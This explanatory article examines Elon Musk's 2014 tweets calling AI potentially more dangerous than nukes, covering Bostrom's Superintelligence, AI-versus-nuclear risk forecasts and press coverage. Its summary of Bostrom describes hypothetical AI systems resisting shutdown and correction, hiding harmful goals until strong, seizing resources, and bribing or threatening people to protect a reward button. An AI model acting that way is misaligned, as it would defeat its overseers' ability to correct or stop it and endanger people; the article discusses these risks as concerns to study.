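# Elon Musk's August 2014 tweet calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes"

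## The August 2014 tweets and the book they recommended

On the evening of 2 August 2014, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter (now X): "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people would find it very hard to control machines much more intelligent than themselves, and might not survive if they failed. Newspapers quoted the tweet's last sentence within days, and Musk was still referring to it in 2026.

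Musk followed the recommendation with two more tweets. *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is ‘potentially more dangerous than nukes’*, published by the technology site The Verge on 3 August, reproduced all three in order. "While on the subject of AI risk", Musk wrote in the second, "Our Final Invention by @jrbarrat is also worth reading". James Barrat is a documentary film-maker, and his 2013 book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. The third was the boot loader tweet: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. Unfortunately ...".

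### The date

Some accounts date the recommendation tweet to 2 August and others to 3 August. Both are right, because Musk posted it on the evening of 2 August in the United States, when it was already 3 August in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

The tweet's ID number establishes when it was posted. According to Twitter's *So what is Snowflake?*, a help page for programmers, a tweet's ID consists of a timestamp, a worker number and a sequence number. WS-DL's *TweetedAt* (2019), a blog post by researchers who study web archives, explains how to recover the time. The last 22 binary digits identify only the machine that issued the ID and the ID's place in that machine's queue, so they can be removed by dividing the ID by 2²², or 4,194,304, and ignoring the remainder. The result is the number of milliseconds since a starting point that Twitter chose in November 2010. Adding 1,288,834,974,657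 converts it to milliseconds since the beginning of 1970, the starting point most computers use to keep time.

For the recommendation tweet, number 495759307346952192, the sum goes like this:

- 495,759,307,346,952,192 ÷ 4,194,304 = 118,198,229,634, ignoring the remainder
- 118,198,229,634 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,407,033,204,291 milliseconds

This comes to 02:33:24 UTC on Sunday, 3 August 2014, which was 10:33 on Saturday evening in New York and 7:33 in California. The copy of the tweet in a *New York Times* article by Metz (2018), *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, is stamped "10:33 PM - Aug 2, 2014", which matches the New York time to the minute. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* also puts the tweet on Saturday, shortly after Musk tweeted praise for a joke in *Guardians of the Galaxy*.

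The times of the other two tweets are less certain. The Verge's copies of all three are dated 3 August. That is the first tweet's date in UTC, so the other dates are presumably in UTC too. If so, Musk posted the boot loader tweet within twenty-one and a half hours of the recommendation tweet, before 8 p.m. on Sunday in New York.

### What Musk had already said and done

Musk's worry about AI predated Bostrom's book. His biographer Walter Isaacson, in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), traces it to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In Isaacson's account, Musk said a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add artificial intelligence to the list of threats. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis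 might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

He then raised the subject with Google co-founder Larry Page, and the two argued about it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why that would matter if machines came to surpass people in intelligence and even consciousness, which he saw as the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of favouring his own species, and Musk agreed that he did. When Musk learned at the end of that year that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and a friend tried to raise the money to stop the sale but failed. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

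Isaacson published this almost a decade after the events, and a biographer's version of a quarrel at a party deserves some caution. The outline has better support, because Musk said similar things in public before the tweet. In March 2014 he joined a $40 million funding round for Vicarious, a secretive company. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) reported that Vicarious wanted to reproduce the human neocortex in computer code. When CNBC asked Musk in June why he had invested, he said he was not after a return and wanted to keep an eye on the field, where he thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome", according to Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On” Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

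The presenters asked what he meant by dangerous. "Potentially, yes," he replied. "I mean, there have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator". In that film a military computer network turns on the people who built it. Musk meant that its makers had not expected this, and he compared the surprise to the Monty Python sketch in which nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. He offered no remedy and said that escaping to Mars would not work, since "the A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly". Musk was also on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which he had joined some months before October 2014, possibly before the tweets.

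*Superintelligence* did not convert Musk. In his June interview, he had already used the word "potentially" and advised people to be careful. In August, he added the nuclear comparison and replaced the film reference with a book whose reasoning people could check.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom uses the word superintelligence for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. He is concerned about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. That definition excludes a disaster from which the survivors could eventually recover, however many people it killed.

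Other species have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominance to cleverer brains, according to a summary of the book by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans might likewise depend on the machines. Bostrom's argument requires only that machines reach roughly the human level at some point, whether by ordinary programming or by copying the workings of a brain, and does not depend on a particular date.

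What happens next depends on speed, and here he offers a simple formula:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O is what Bostrom calls optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. As long as human engineers do the work, O depends on their number and skill. Once the system does most of the work on itself, O grows along with I. Growth is then exponential if R stays constant, and faster still if R falls as the system gets better. But if R rises in step with I, because the easy improvements run out, the system improves only at a steady pace, and a steeper rise in R would slow it further. Bostrom thought that the jump from human level to superintelligence, if it came, would probably be explosive. That is a judgement about R, which nobody in 2014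 had a good way to measure. A reader who expects slow progress can accept the formula without sharing the alarm, since people would have time to notice and correct mistakes.

Bostrom then argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or kind, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In a passage that Pasick quoted in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, Bostrom grants that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare. But he thinks it is just as possible, and "probably technically easier", to build one whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

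Even a machine with the harmless-sounding goal of computing pi could always use more hardware, which takes matter and energy, because pi has no last digit. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off or rewriting its goal, since either would end the calculation. Bostrom claims that nearly every goal produces the same intermediate aims: stay running, keep the goal intact, get smarter, and acquire resources. A system could pursue all of these without hating people. Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's whom Pasick also quotes, compared the system's attitude to that of builders, who do not take ant colonies into account when they put up a house. Barrat's book makes much the same argument. He expects such systems to seek self-preservation and resources whatever their ostensible purpose, unless their makers give them meticulous instructions to the contrary.

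Bostrom therefore concludes that people must work out how to control a superintelligence before they build one. Building one and watching how it behaves is a poor test, because a system with harmful goals would have reason to cooperate while it was weak and to stop once it was strong. By then it might be able to resist correction. The book opens with a fable on this theme. A flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl chick as a servant, and all but one or two want to find the owl before thinking about how to tame it.

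Bostrom also uses an image closer to Musk's. He writes that humans facing the prospect of an intelligence explosion are like small children playing with a bomb, far too immature to handle something so powerful. One sensible child might put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger within reach, and no adult to call.

The argument is probably weakest in the step from the claim about goals to the conclusion. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, but this does not show that it will have a bad one, since engineers do not pick goals at random. Bostrom therefore has to add that goals compatible with human survival are hard to write down in a form that a machine will follow as intended. He gives many examples of instructions that go wrong, such as an order to make people happy that the machine carries out by tampering with their brains. These examples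 make the difficulty credible but do not show how great it is. Much of the book is conditional in this way, which fits Musk's "potentially" well enough.

### The boot loader

A boot loader is the small program that runs when someone switches on a computer. It prepares the machine, loads the operating system (the main program that everything else depends on) and hands over control. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay that starts from the boot loader tweet, adds that the computer does not necessarily delete the boot loader afterwards. The program stops being active because its work is done.

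If humanity is the biological boot loader, then all of human history is a start-up routine in which evolution produces people, people produce digital minds, and the digital minds run things from then on. Musk hoped that we are not "just" the boot loader, which leaves open the possibility that humans could build a superintelligence and still have a future of their own.

The boot loader tweet expresses a different worry from the recommendation tweet. Nuclear weapons are dangerous because they destroy, and the advice to be "super careful" suits something that might go off. A boot loader finishes successfully, and then something else takes over. The metaphor leaves open whether humans die, live on at the margins or fade away over centuries, and it would fit even a handover that people went along with. In that respect the tweet is closer to Musk's quarrel with Page than to *The Terminator*. By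 Isaacson's account, Page had described roughly this outcome and seen nothing wrong with it. The Arena essay goes further and suggests that building superintelligence might be the purpose of human life. Musk expresses his disapproval outside the metaphor, with the words "hope" and "unfortunately".

Bostrom also imagines a future full of technological marvels in which no conscious being is left to enjoy them, and likens it to a Disneyland with no children. By his definition, this would be an existential catastrophe even if it happened without violence. Some people in 2014 rejected the idea that AI would replace humans. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist then working at Google, had said earlier that year that humans would keep up with AI by merging with it, a remark that the same Verge report quoted against Musk.

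The two tweets also make different claims. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" describes how bad AI could be, not how likely the bad outcome is. In the boot loader tweet, Musk called replacement by digital superintelligence "increasingly probable", but he gave no number. The phrase could describe a rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, or from 50 per cent to 90. He also did not say why he thought the probability was rising.

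## What "more dangerous than nukes" means and whether it holds

Musk gave no argument for the nukes comparison, and people could agree with it while believing quite different things. He might have meant any of these:

- The worst outcome AI could cause is worse than the worst outcome nuclear weapons could cause.
- AI is more likely to cause a disaster.
- AI has the greater expected harm, which is what you get by multiplying the harm of each possible disaster by its probability and adding up the results.
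- People have less control over AI than over nuclear weapons, or will have less.

A danger can rank high on one of these and low on another. A large asteroid could kill everyone on Earth, but car crashes are far more likely and kill far more people in an ordinary century.

The word "potentially" affects each claim differently. It adds almost nothing to the claim about the worst case, which is already about what could happen. It greatly weakens the claim about probability, because "potentially more likely" only means that AI might be the likelier cause of disaster, and almost no evidence could refute that. It also weakens the claim about expected harm, which depends on probability. It moves the claim about control into the future. People had little trouble switching off AI systems in 2014, so Musk was presumably thinking of systems that did not exist yet.

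The worst-case reading fits the tweet best, since Musk had just recommended a book about how humanity might lose its future. It is also the easiest to defend. (When he repeated the comparison in 2018 he dropped the "potentially", which made it a much bolder claim.)

There is a good case for the control reading too. Bostrom expects an unfriendly superintelligence to stop anyone from replacing it, whereas a warhead can't resist being dismantled. But human control of nuclear weapons has been less reliable than that contrast suggests. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom by Khatchadourian (2015), reports that Bostrom's institute had named two of its rooms after Soviet officers who averted nuclear war. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis and talked its captain out of a nuclear strike the captain had ordered.

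### Whether Bostrom makes the comparison

According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom argues in the book that true AI might be more dangerous than every previous threat from technology, "even nuclear weapons". If so, Musk was only repeating what he had read.

Bostrom is less specific in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the problem "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". That would rank it above nuclear weapons, which humanity has faced since 1945, but he does not mention them there. He bases the claim on the difficulty of control and his view that people will probably get only one chance at it. In his image of children with a bomb, the bomb stands for AI itself. The publisher uses the same metaphor in its description of the book, asking how one could achieve a "controlled detonation".

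The explicit comparison therefore looks like Musk's interpretation of something Bostrom had implied. Musk may not have got the idea from the book itself. The two had evidently discussed the subject before it came out, since Bostrom's acknowledgements include Musk among some sixty people he thanks for extensive discussions. Bostrom was also more cautious in print than Musk. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, though he thinks ignoring superintelligence would be a worse mistake.

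### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whom Bostrom also thanks, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Unaligned AI roughly means AI that pursues goals at odds with human values. By Ord's estimates, it is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe in that period.

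Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure is three times too high and his nuclear figure three times too low, AI is still the larger risk, at 1 in 30 against 3 in 1,000, or about eleven to one. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found a margin of three surprisingly confident for such a topic and thought that even the order of magnitude might be uncertain. A commenter on the post pointed out that rounding to the nearest power of ten already produces errors of up to a factor of about three.

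MichaelA also could not tell what Ord had counted as unaligned AI. The 1 in 10 might cover only systems that seize power for themselves, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious owner or destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of doing their job. If it includes systems that destabilise nuclear strategy, the same nuclear war could count under both unaligned AI and nuclear war.

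Ord's figures leave out every nuclear war from which humanity would eventually recover, and such a war could still be the worst event in history. In a rough calculation that assumes a world population of 8 billion and treats any existential catastrophe as the loss of everyone, the expected loss is 800 million people from AI (a tenth of 8 billion) and 8 million from nuclear war (a thousandth). A recoverable nuclear war that killed 1 billion people would need a probability of about 79 per cent over the century to close the gap of 792 million. Someone who accepts Ord's numbers should therefore accept Musk's comparison for expected harm too, unless they think such a war is at least that likely.

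### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many people's judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize for it, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who did it best.

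A global catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear: superforecasters | AI: AI experts | Nuclear: nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

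Whether superforecasters rank AI above nuclear weapons depends on what "dangerous" means. They thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, took the catastrophe figures to mean that superforecasters consider AI "half as dangerous as nuclear weapons", though the extinction figures support the opposite ranking.

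Dividing the superforecasters' medians gives a rough idea of why. They imply that a nuclear catastrophe, if it happened, would have about a 2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, compared with about 18 per cent for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic, which are unlikely targets. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Some also doubted that an AI system would go after remote populations. Others replied that such a system might need to succeed only once, and listed nuclear weapons among the means it could use.

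The specialists' median risk estimates were higher for AI than for nuclear weapons on both measures. This supports Musk's claim less than it appears to, because the estimates came from different groups, with AI experts rating AI and nuclear experts rating nuclear weapons. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, compared with about 30 AI experts.

The comparison also depends on the date. For the period up to 2030, superforecasters rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause both catastrophe (0.5 per cent against 0.01) and extinction (0.001 per cent against 0.0001). By 2050, they rated AI the greater extinction risk. Hadshar also reports a survey taken after the tournament, in which the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The word "potentially" in the tweet implies a similar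 assumption, since the claim is about how dangerous AI would be if people succeeded in building it.

Expected harm is nearly a tie on the superforecasters' numbers. Suppose that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a fifth of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, and that extinction kills all 8 billion. Subtracting the chance of extinction from the chance of catastrophe gives the chance of the lesser disaster, though medians do not subtract exactly:

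- AI: 1.75% × 1.6 billion + 0.38% × 8 billion ≈ 58 million expected deaths
- Nuclear weapons: 3.93% × 1.6 billion + 0.074% × 8 billion ≈ 69 million expected deaths

By this measure, AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons if the lesser disaster kills 12 per cent of humanity instead of 20, or if extinction counts as a loss of 12 billion people rather than 8 billion, to allow for some of those who would never be born. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will side with Musk here, but how much weight they deserve is a question of values that forecasters can't settle.

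The wording of the questions may have affected these estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to an experiment in the institute's report. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities. The bias would presumably push AI and nuclear estimates in the same direction, so it casts more doubt on the size of the estimates than on which risk ranks higher.

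The choice of experts could also affect the order. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much.

### Newer forecasts

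The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, and both its forecasts and Ord's table are now historical estimates. No later study repeats the comparison exactly. In the 2024 study *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent, according to the summary on PR Newswire. These figures are not comparable with the tournament's 4 and 8 per cent, because the tournament's threshold was about 80 times as many deaths.

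The best recent evidence on AI comes from a regular survey of experts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

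The institute asked about catastrophes from any cause, but not about nuclear war separately. With rapid AI progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. The remaining third covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, so AI ranks above nuclear war even on the measure where superforecasters ranked it below in 2022. With slow progress, AI's share falls to about 30 per cent, so nuclear war could be the larger danger. The split assumes that respondents could separate the causes, but some said they could not because AI was becoming entangled with every other route to catastrophe.

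People still disagree far more about AI than about nuclear war. In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with sharply different views on AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group changed its estimate much after they worked together. The sceptics' figure is close to Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

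### Objections

Many people object to the tweet because nuclear weapons exist and have killed people, while superintelligence in 2014 was an idea in a book. This is a good reason to think nuclear war the more probable disaster in the near term, which is consistent with the forecasts for 2030. The objection is weaker if the tweet is read as a claim about the worst case, because the worst case is an extrapolation for both dangers. Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity, and when the tournament's forecasters looked for the historical rate of nuclear catastrophes on that scale, their most common answer was zero. The nuclear extrapolation is based on better evidence, though, because the arsenals are real and people have recorded the near misses.

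Caspar Henderson, reviewing the book for *The Guardian* in July 2014, about two weeks before the tweet, reported that some of Bostrom's colleagues ranked nuclear war and weapons based on biotechnology and nanotechnology above AI. They may have been answering a different question from Musk's. Hadshar's post cites an older survey by Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, in which the estimate was 5 per cent both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for it causing extinction. Respondents apparently expected an AI disaster of that size to kill everyone. Someone who shared that view could rank nuclear war first because they considered a terrible but survivable one more likely, and this would not contradict the tweet.

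Another objection is that the comparison makes no sense because a nuclear weapon is built to destroy, while AI is a general tool with many uses. Musk did not mention AI's benefits, and "more dangerous" does not mean "worse overall". But Bostrom's argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not a weapon. Usefulness can even add to the danger. Some tournament forecasters expected people to hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently. Governments have also begun to treat some general tools rather like arms. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied an export-control directive to two of Anthropic's models, suspending access for all foreign nationals.

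AI can also become part of the nuclear arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is entering nuclear, biological and cyber security. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command and control the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Faster machines leave commanders less time in a crisis for the kind of judgement Arkhipov exercised. This is a problem for Musk's comparison, which treats AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers even though AI could set off a nuclear war. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk avoids the problem by naming AI alongside nuclear war without ranking them.

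Many AI researchers thought the worry was premature. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that AI systems could barely guide robots to open doors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher said he worried about AI's dangers as little as he worried about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought the debate was about religion, with people using an end-of-days story to cope with being human. Lanier's point may explain why some people find the fear attractive, but it does not show that the fear is wrong. The objection that the worry is premature does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom sets no date. If the control problem is as hard as he thinks, people would want to start working on it decades early.

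AI progress since then has counted much more against the sceptics than against Bostrom. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 predictions with events. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and AI experts 8.6 per cent. That should lower confidence in the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but only slightly, because participants who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term.

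By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert on its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AI will outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job before 2100, and expected this around 2050 if it happens. That is still a long way off, but the comparison to overpopulation on Mars no longer fits. Progress has strengthened the case that superintelligence is possible more than the case that it would be disastrous, because success at mathematics doesn't show that a machine is uncontrollable.

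Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one that does not depend on AI staying weak. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and accept that it could be transformative, but expect the change to take decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, not a superintelligence in the making. If they are right, societies will have time to notice dangers and build defences. That would make a catastrophe less likely, but the worst case would be just as bad. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the 2026 panel thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for this.

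## The press coverage and its effect on the book

News sites picked up the recommendation tweet within a day, and many quoted it fairly. The Verge, VentureBeat, Business Insider (2014) and International Business Times all kept "potentially" in their headlines. Four others changed the claim: the British newspaper The Independent, the Russian state broadcaster RT (2014), the American news site Raw Story (2014), and the military news site Defense One, which ran Pasick's article.

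| Outlet | Headline | What Musk wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent | AI "is 'more dangerous than nukes'" | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| RT | AI "will be 'more dangerous than nukes'" | "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
| Defense One (Pasick) | "Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes" | "We need to be super careful with AI" |
| Raw Story | Applied "increasingly probable" to the nukes comparison | Applied "increasingly probable" to humanity being a boot loader |

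In their headlines, The Independent and RT both began quoting Musk just after the word "potentially", so the quotations were accurate but the claims were not. The headline with "is" meant that AI in 2014 was already more dangerous than that year's nuclear arsenals, which not even Bostrom believed. The one with "will be" was a forecast, which Musk had not made. Both outlets included "potentially" in the story itself, so the damage was limited to people who read only the headline, who may have been most of the readers on Twitter.

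Raw Story made the worse mistake. Musk had not said how likely an AI disaster was, but in its headline Raw Story took a likelihood from a tweet about something else and applied it to AI. Anyone who read past the headline could have caught the error, because the story reproduced both tweets in full.

Pasick kept the hedge "could", but the word "robots" is misleading because a superintelligence doesn't need a body. The word also reminds readers of *The Terminator*, even though Musk had just moved from citing that film to citing a book. International Business Times said that *Superintelligence*, a nonfiction book, "involves a robot uprising". VentureBeat and Raw Story both illustrated their stories with a stock picture called "Robot cyborg war machine".

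Some of the rewording was in the articles themselves. Newcomb (2014) opened the ABC News article *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* by saying that Musk feared AI most, not nuclear war. He may well have felt that way, but he had not written it. On 5 August, a headline in *The Times* of London had "may wipe out the human race" in quotation marks. The phrase is in none of Musk's three tweets, though the paper may have been quoting someone else.

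### Who explained the argument

Pasick gave by far the fullest account of why anyone would believe this. Besides the example of the machine that calculates pi, he included one from Dewey about a machine that only answers questions. Its makers press a button whenever it solves an engineering problem, and its goal is to get as many presses as possible. If it became clever enough, it might bribe or threaten someone into building it a factory, cover much of the Earth with machinery to guard the button, then deal with anyone who might interfere with future presses. A reader who had never heard of Bostrom could learn his main idea from this example, that confining a machine and giving it a dull goal offer little protection.

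The Independent also summarised the book, including Bostrom's view that a well-designed superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, but it misreported his evidence about dates. It said 90 per cent of top researchers guessed that human-level AI would arrive between 2075 and 2090. The book gives the years by which experts put the chance of human-level AI at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, so the late dates seem to be when a typical expert was 90 per cent sure it would have arrived, not when nine in ten experts expected it. The mistake made AI sound further off than the experts thought. The Register repeated the dates the following year.

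Other outlets relied on Musk's fame. Newcomb wrote that when he talks about the future, "the world listens". *Elon Musk calls Artificial Intelligence ‘potentially more dangerous than nukes’* (Cheredar, 2014) told VentureBeat's readers that when a billionaire who has disrupted payments, cars and space travel gives a warning, "it's best just to listen". Raw Story thought it significant that "someone of Musk's stature" took human extinction seriously, "even if it is just on Twitter".

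This is a poor argument, since building rockets doesn't make anyone an authority on machine intelligence, but it does explain why the tweet was news. Bostrom had been arguing for years that AI could be dangerous, and his book had already been on sale in Britain for a month.

Some of the press attention extended beyond the book to research institutes. Business Insider wrote that Musk "doesn't appear to have been exaggerating" and described Bostrom's institute and its counterpart in Cambridge. The Cambridge centre noted in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a notice dated 5 August, that reporters had named both among the few places studying such risks.

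### A timeline of the book's first summer

Whether the tweet raised the book's profile depends on what else was happening at the time:

- **2 and 3 July 2014:** the Kindle edition comes out, followed by the British hardback.
- **13 and 17 July:** the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* review it.
- **2 August:** Musk posts the recommendation tweet.
- **9 and 10 August:** *The Economist* and *The Telegraph* review it.
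- **1 to 3 September:** the hardback comes out in the United States. Newcomb gave the date as 1 September and Amazon gave it as 3 September.
- **3 to 12 September:** Bostrom tours the United States.
- **8 September:** *The New York Times* publishes its list of best-selling science books for August, with *Superintelligence* in 17th place.

It is odd that Bostrom's book reached an American bestseller list for a month in which American shops did not yet have it. On 16 July a member of a futurist mailing list pointed out that the book was available from Amazon in Britain, but Americans could only pre-order the hardback.

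E-book sales probably explain the place of Bostrom's book on the *Times* science list, if the *Times* counted e-books. A price-tracking site recorded the Kindle edition on Amazon.com at $19.99 on 18 July, two weeks before the tweet. On 25 August, about a week before the American hardback appeared, a customer marked by Amazon as a verified buyer reviewed the Kindle edition. Americans could therefore buy the e-book throughout August. Imported hardbacks, or shops that put their stock out early, might have added a few sales.

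Seventeenth place is also more modest than it sounds, because a book can rank 17th among science titles without coming near the main non-fiction list. The science list was a monthly chart for one subject, and the *Times* was then adding many more such charts, on topics from travel to animals, according to Publishers Weekly's *NYT Revamps Bestseller Lists*.

Oxford University Press nevertheless describes the paperback as a "New York Times bestseller", and Bostrom (2024), on the web page for his later book *Deep Utopia*, calls *Superintelligence* a "surprise" one. Neither says which list. *Superintelligence* may have made another list in the autumn, when the hardback was out and Bostrom was on tour.

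### Sales

No sales figures for 2014 appear to be public. The nearest substitute is an archived Amazon.com page from 11 September, which ranks Bostrom's book 1,284th among all books on the site, a very good position for a 352-page work of philosophy from a university press. Copies seem to have run short early on, which delayed some orders and suggests that the publisher had expected a smaller audience.

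Neither fact isolates the tweet's effect. By 11 September almost six weeks had passed, the American hardback was about a week old, and Bostrom was speaking at Google that same day. Amazon ranks from late July and 4 August would be far more useful than the one that survives.

On the archived page, Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" section paired the book with Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which Musk had also recommended that weekend. His recommendations may have led people to buy both, but the books cover the same subject, and anyone browsing for one might have found the other without his help.

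### The case that the tweet helped

Oxford University Press used Musk's tweet to promote Bostrom's book. Its page for the 2016 paperback lists ten endorsements. The eighth is Musk's tweet, including the nuclear comparison, with only the book's title and author left out.

Others shortened the quotation. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute listed Musk's endorsement second, after Bill Gates's, and ended it before the nuclear comparison. The online bookshop Tertulia listed Musk first but quoted only "Worth reading". The institute gave no reason for its cut, but it may have preferred not to advertise a scholarly book with the tweet's most dramatic line.

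All this came after September 2014, when the book's Amazon page carried praise from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as two reviews, but nothing from Musk. A printed endorsement also shows only that the publisher expected it to help sales, since books that fail carry endorsements too.

Journalists made the connection more directly. In May 2015 an interviewer for The Register wrote in *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* that Bostrom was perhaps most famous for *Superintelligence*, "particularly since" Musk had referred to it. This is good evidence of how one technology reporter saw Bostrom nine months after the tweet, but weaker evidence about book buyers. The headline is also wrong about Musk's history, since he was worried about AI at least two years before the book came out. In *There’s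 a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book*, a reviewer for the culture magazine PopMatters wrote that the book had apparently prompted Musk's comments, which then prompted a debate among scientists and philosophers on the website Edge. By that account, Musk promoted the subject at least as much as the book.

In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his history of people who work on preventing catastrophes, Tom Ough (2025) calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "a wild success" and credits this partly to Bostrom's knack for storytelling. In the next sentence, he reports that Musk and Gates praised the book in public, but he doesn't make clear whether their praise helped it succeed or was a sign that it already had. Both are probably true, since famous people tend to recommend books that other people are already talking about.

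Bostrom does not seem to have explained the sales. The word "surprise" suggests he had not expected them, but he doesn't say on that page what caused them. His former colleague Anders Sandberg covers the same years in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He writes that the book "helped spark a global conversation" and does not credit the tweet. An institute's history of itself is likely to stress its research over a celebrity's remark, so the omission is weak evidence about the tweet's effect.

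### Other explanations

Several other prominent people drew attention to the book or its subject. Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" it, and the publisher put his endorsement first. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and would co-found OpenAI later that year, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Stephen Hawking's warnings were about AI in general, but The Register named him with Musk and Gates as the people who had put the subject in the headlines. Ough adds that the philosopher Derek Parfit reportedly considered the book important.

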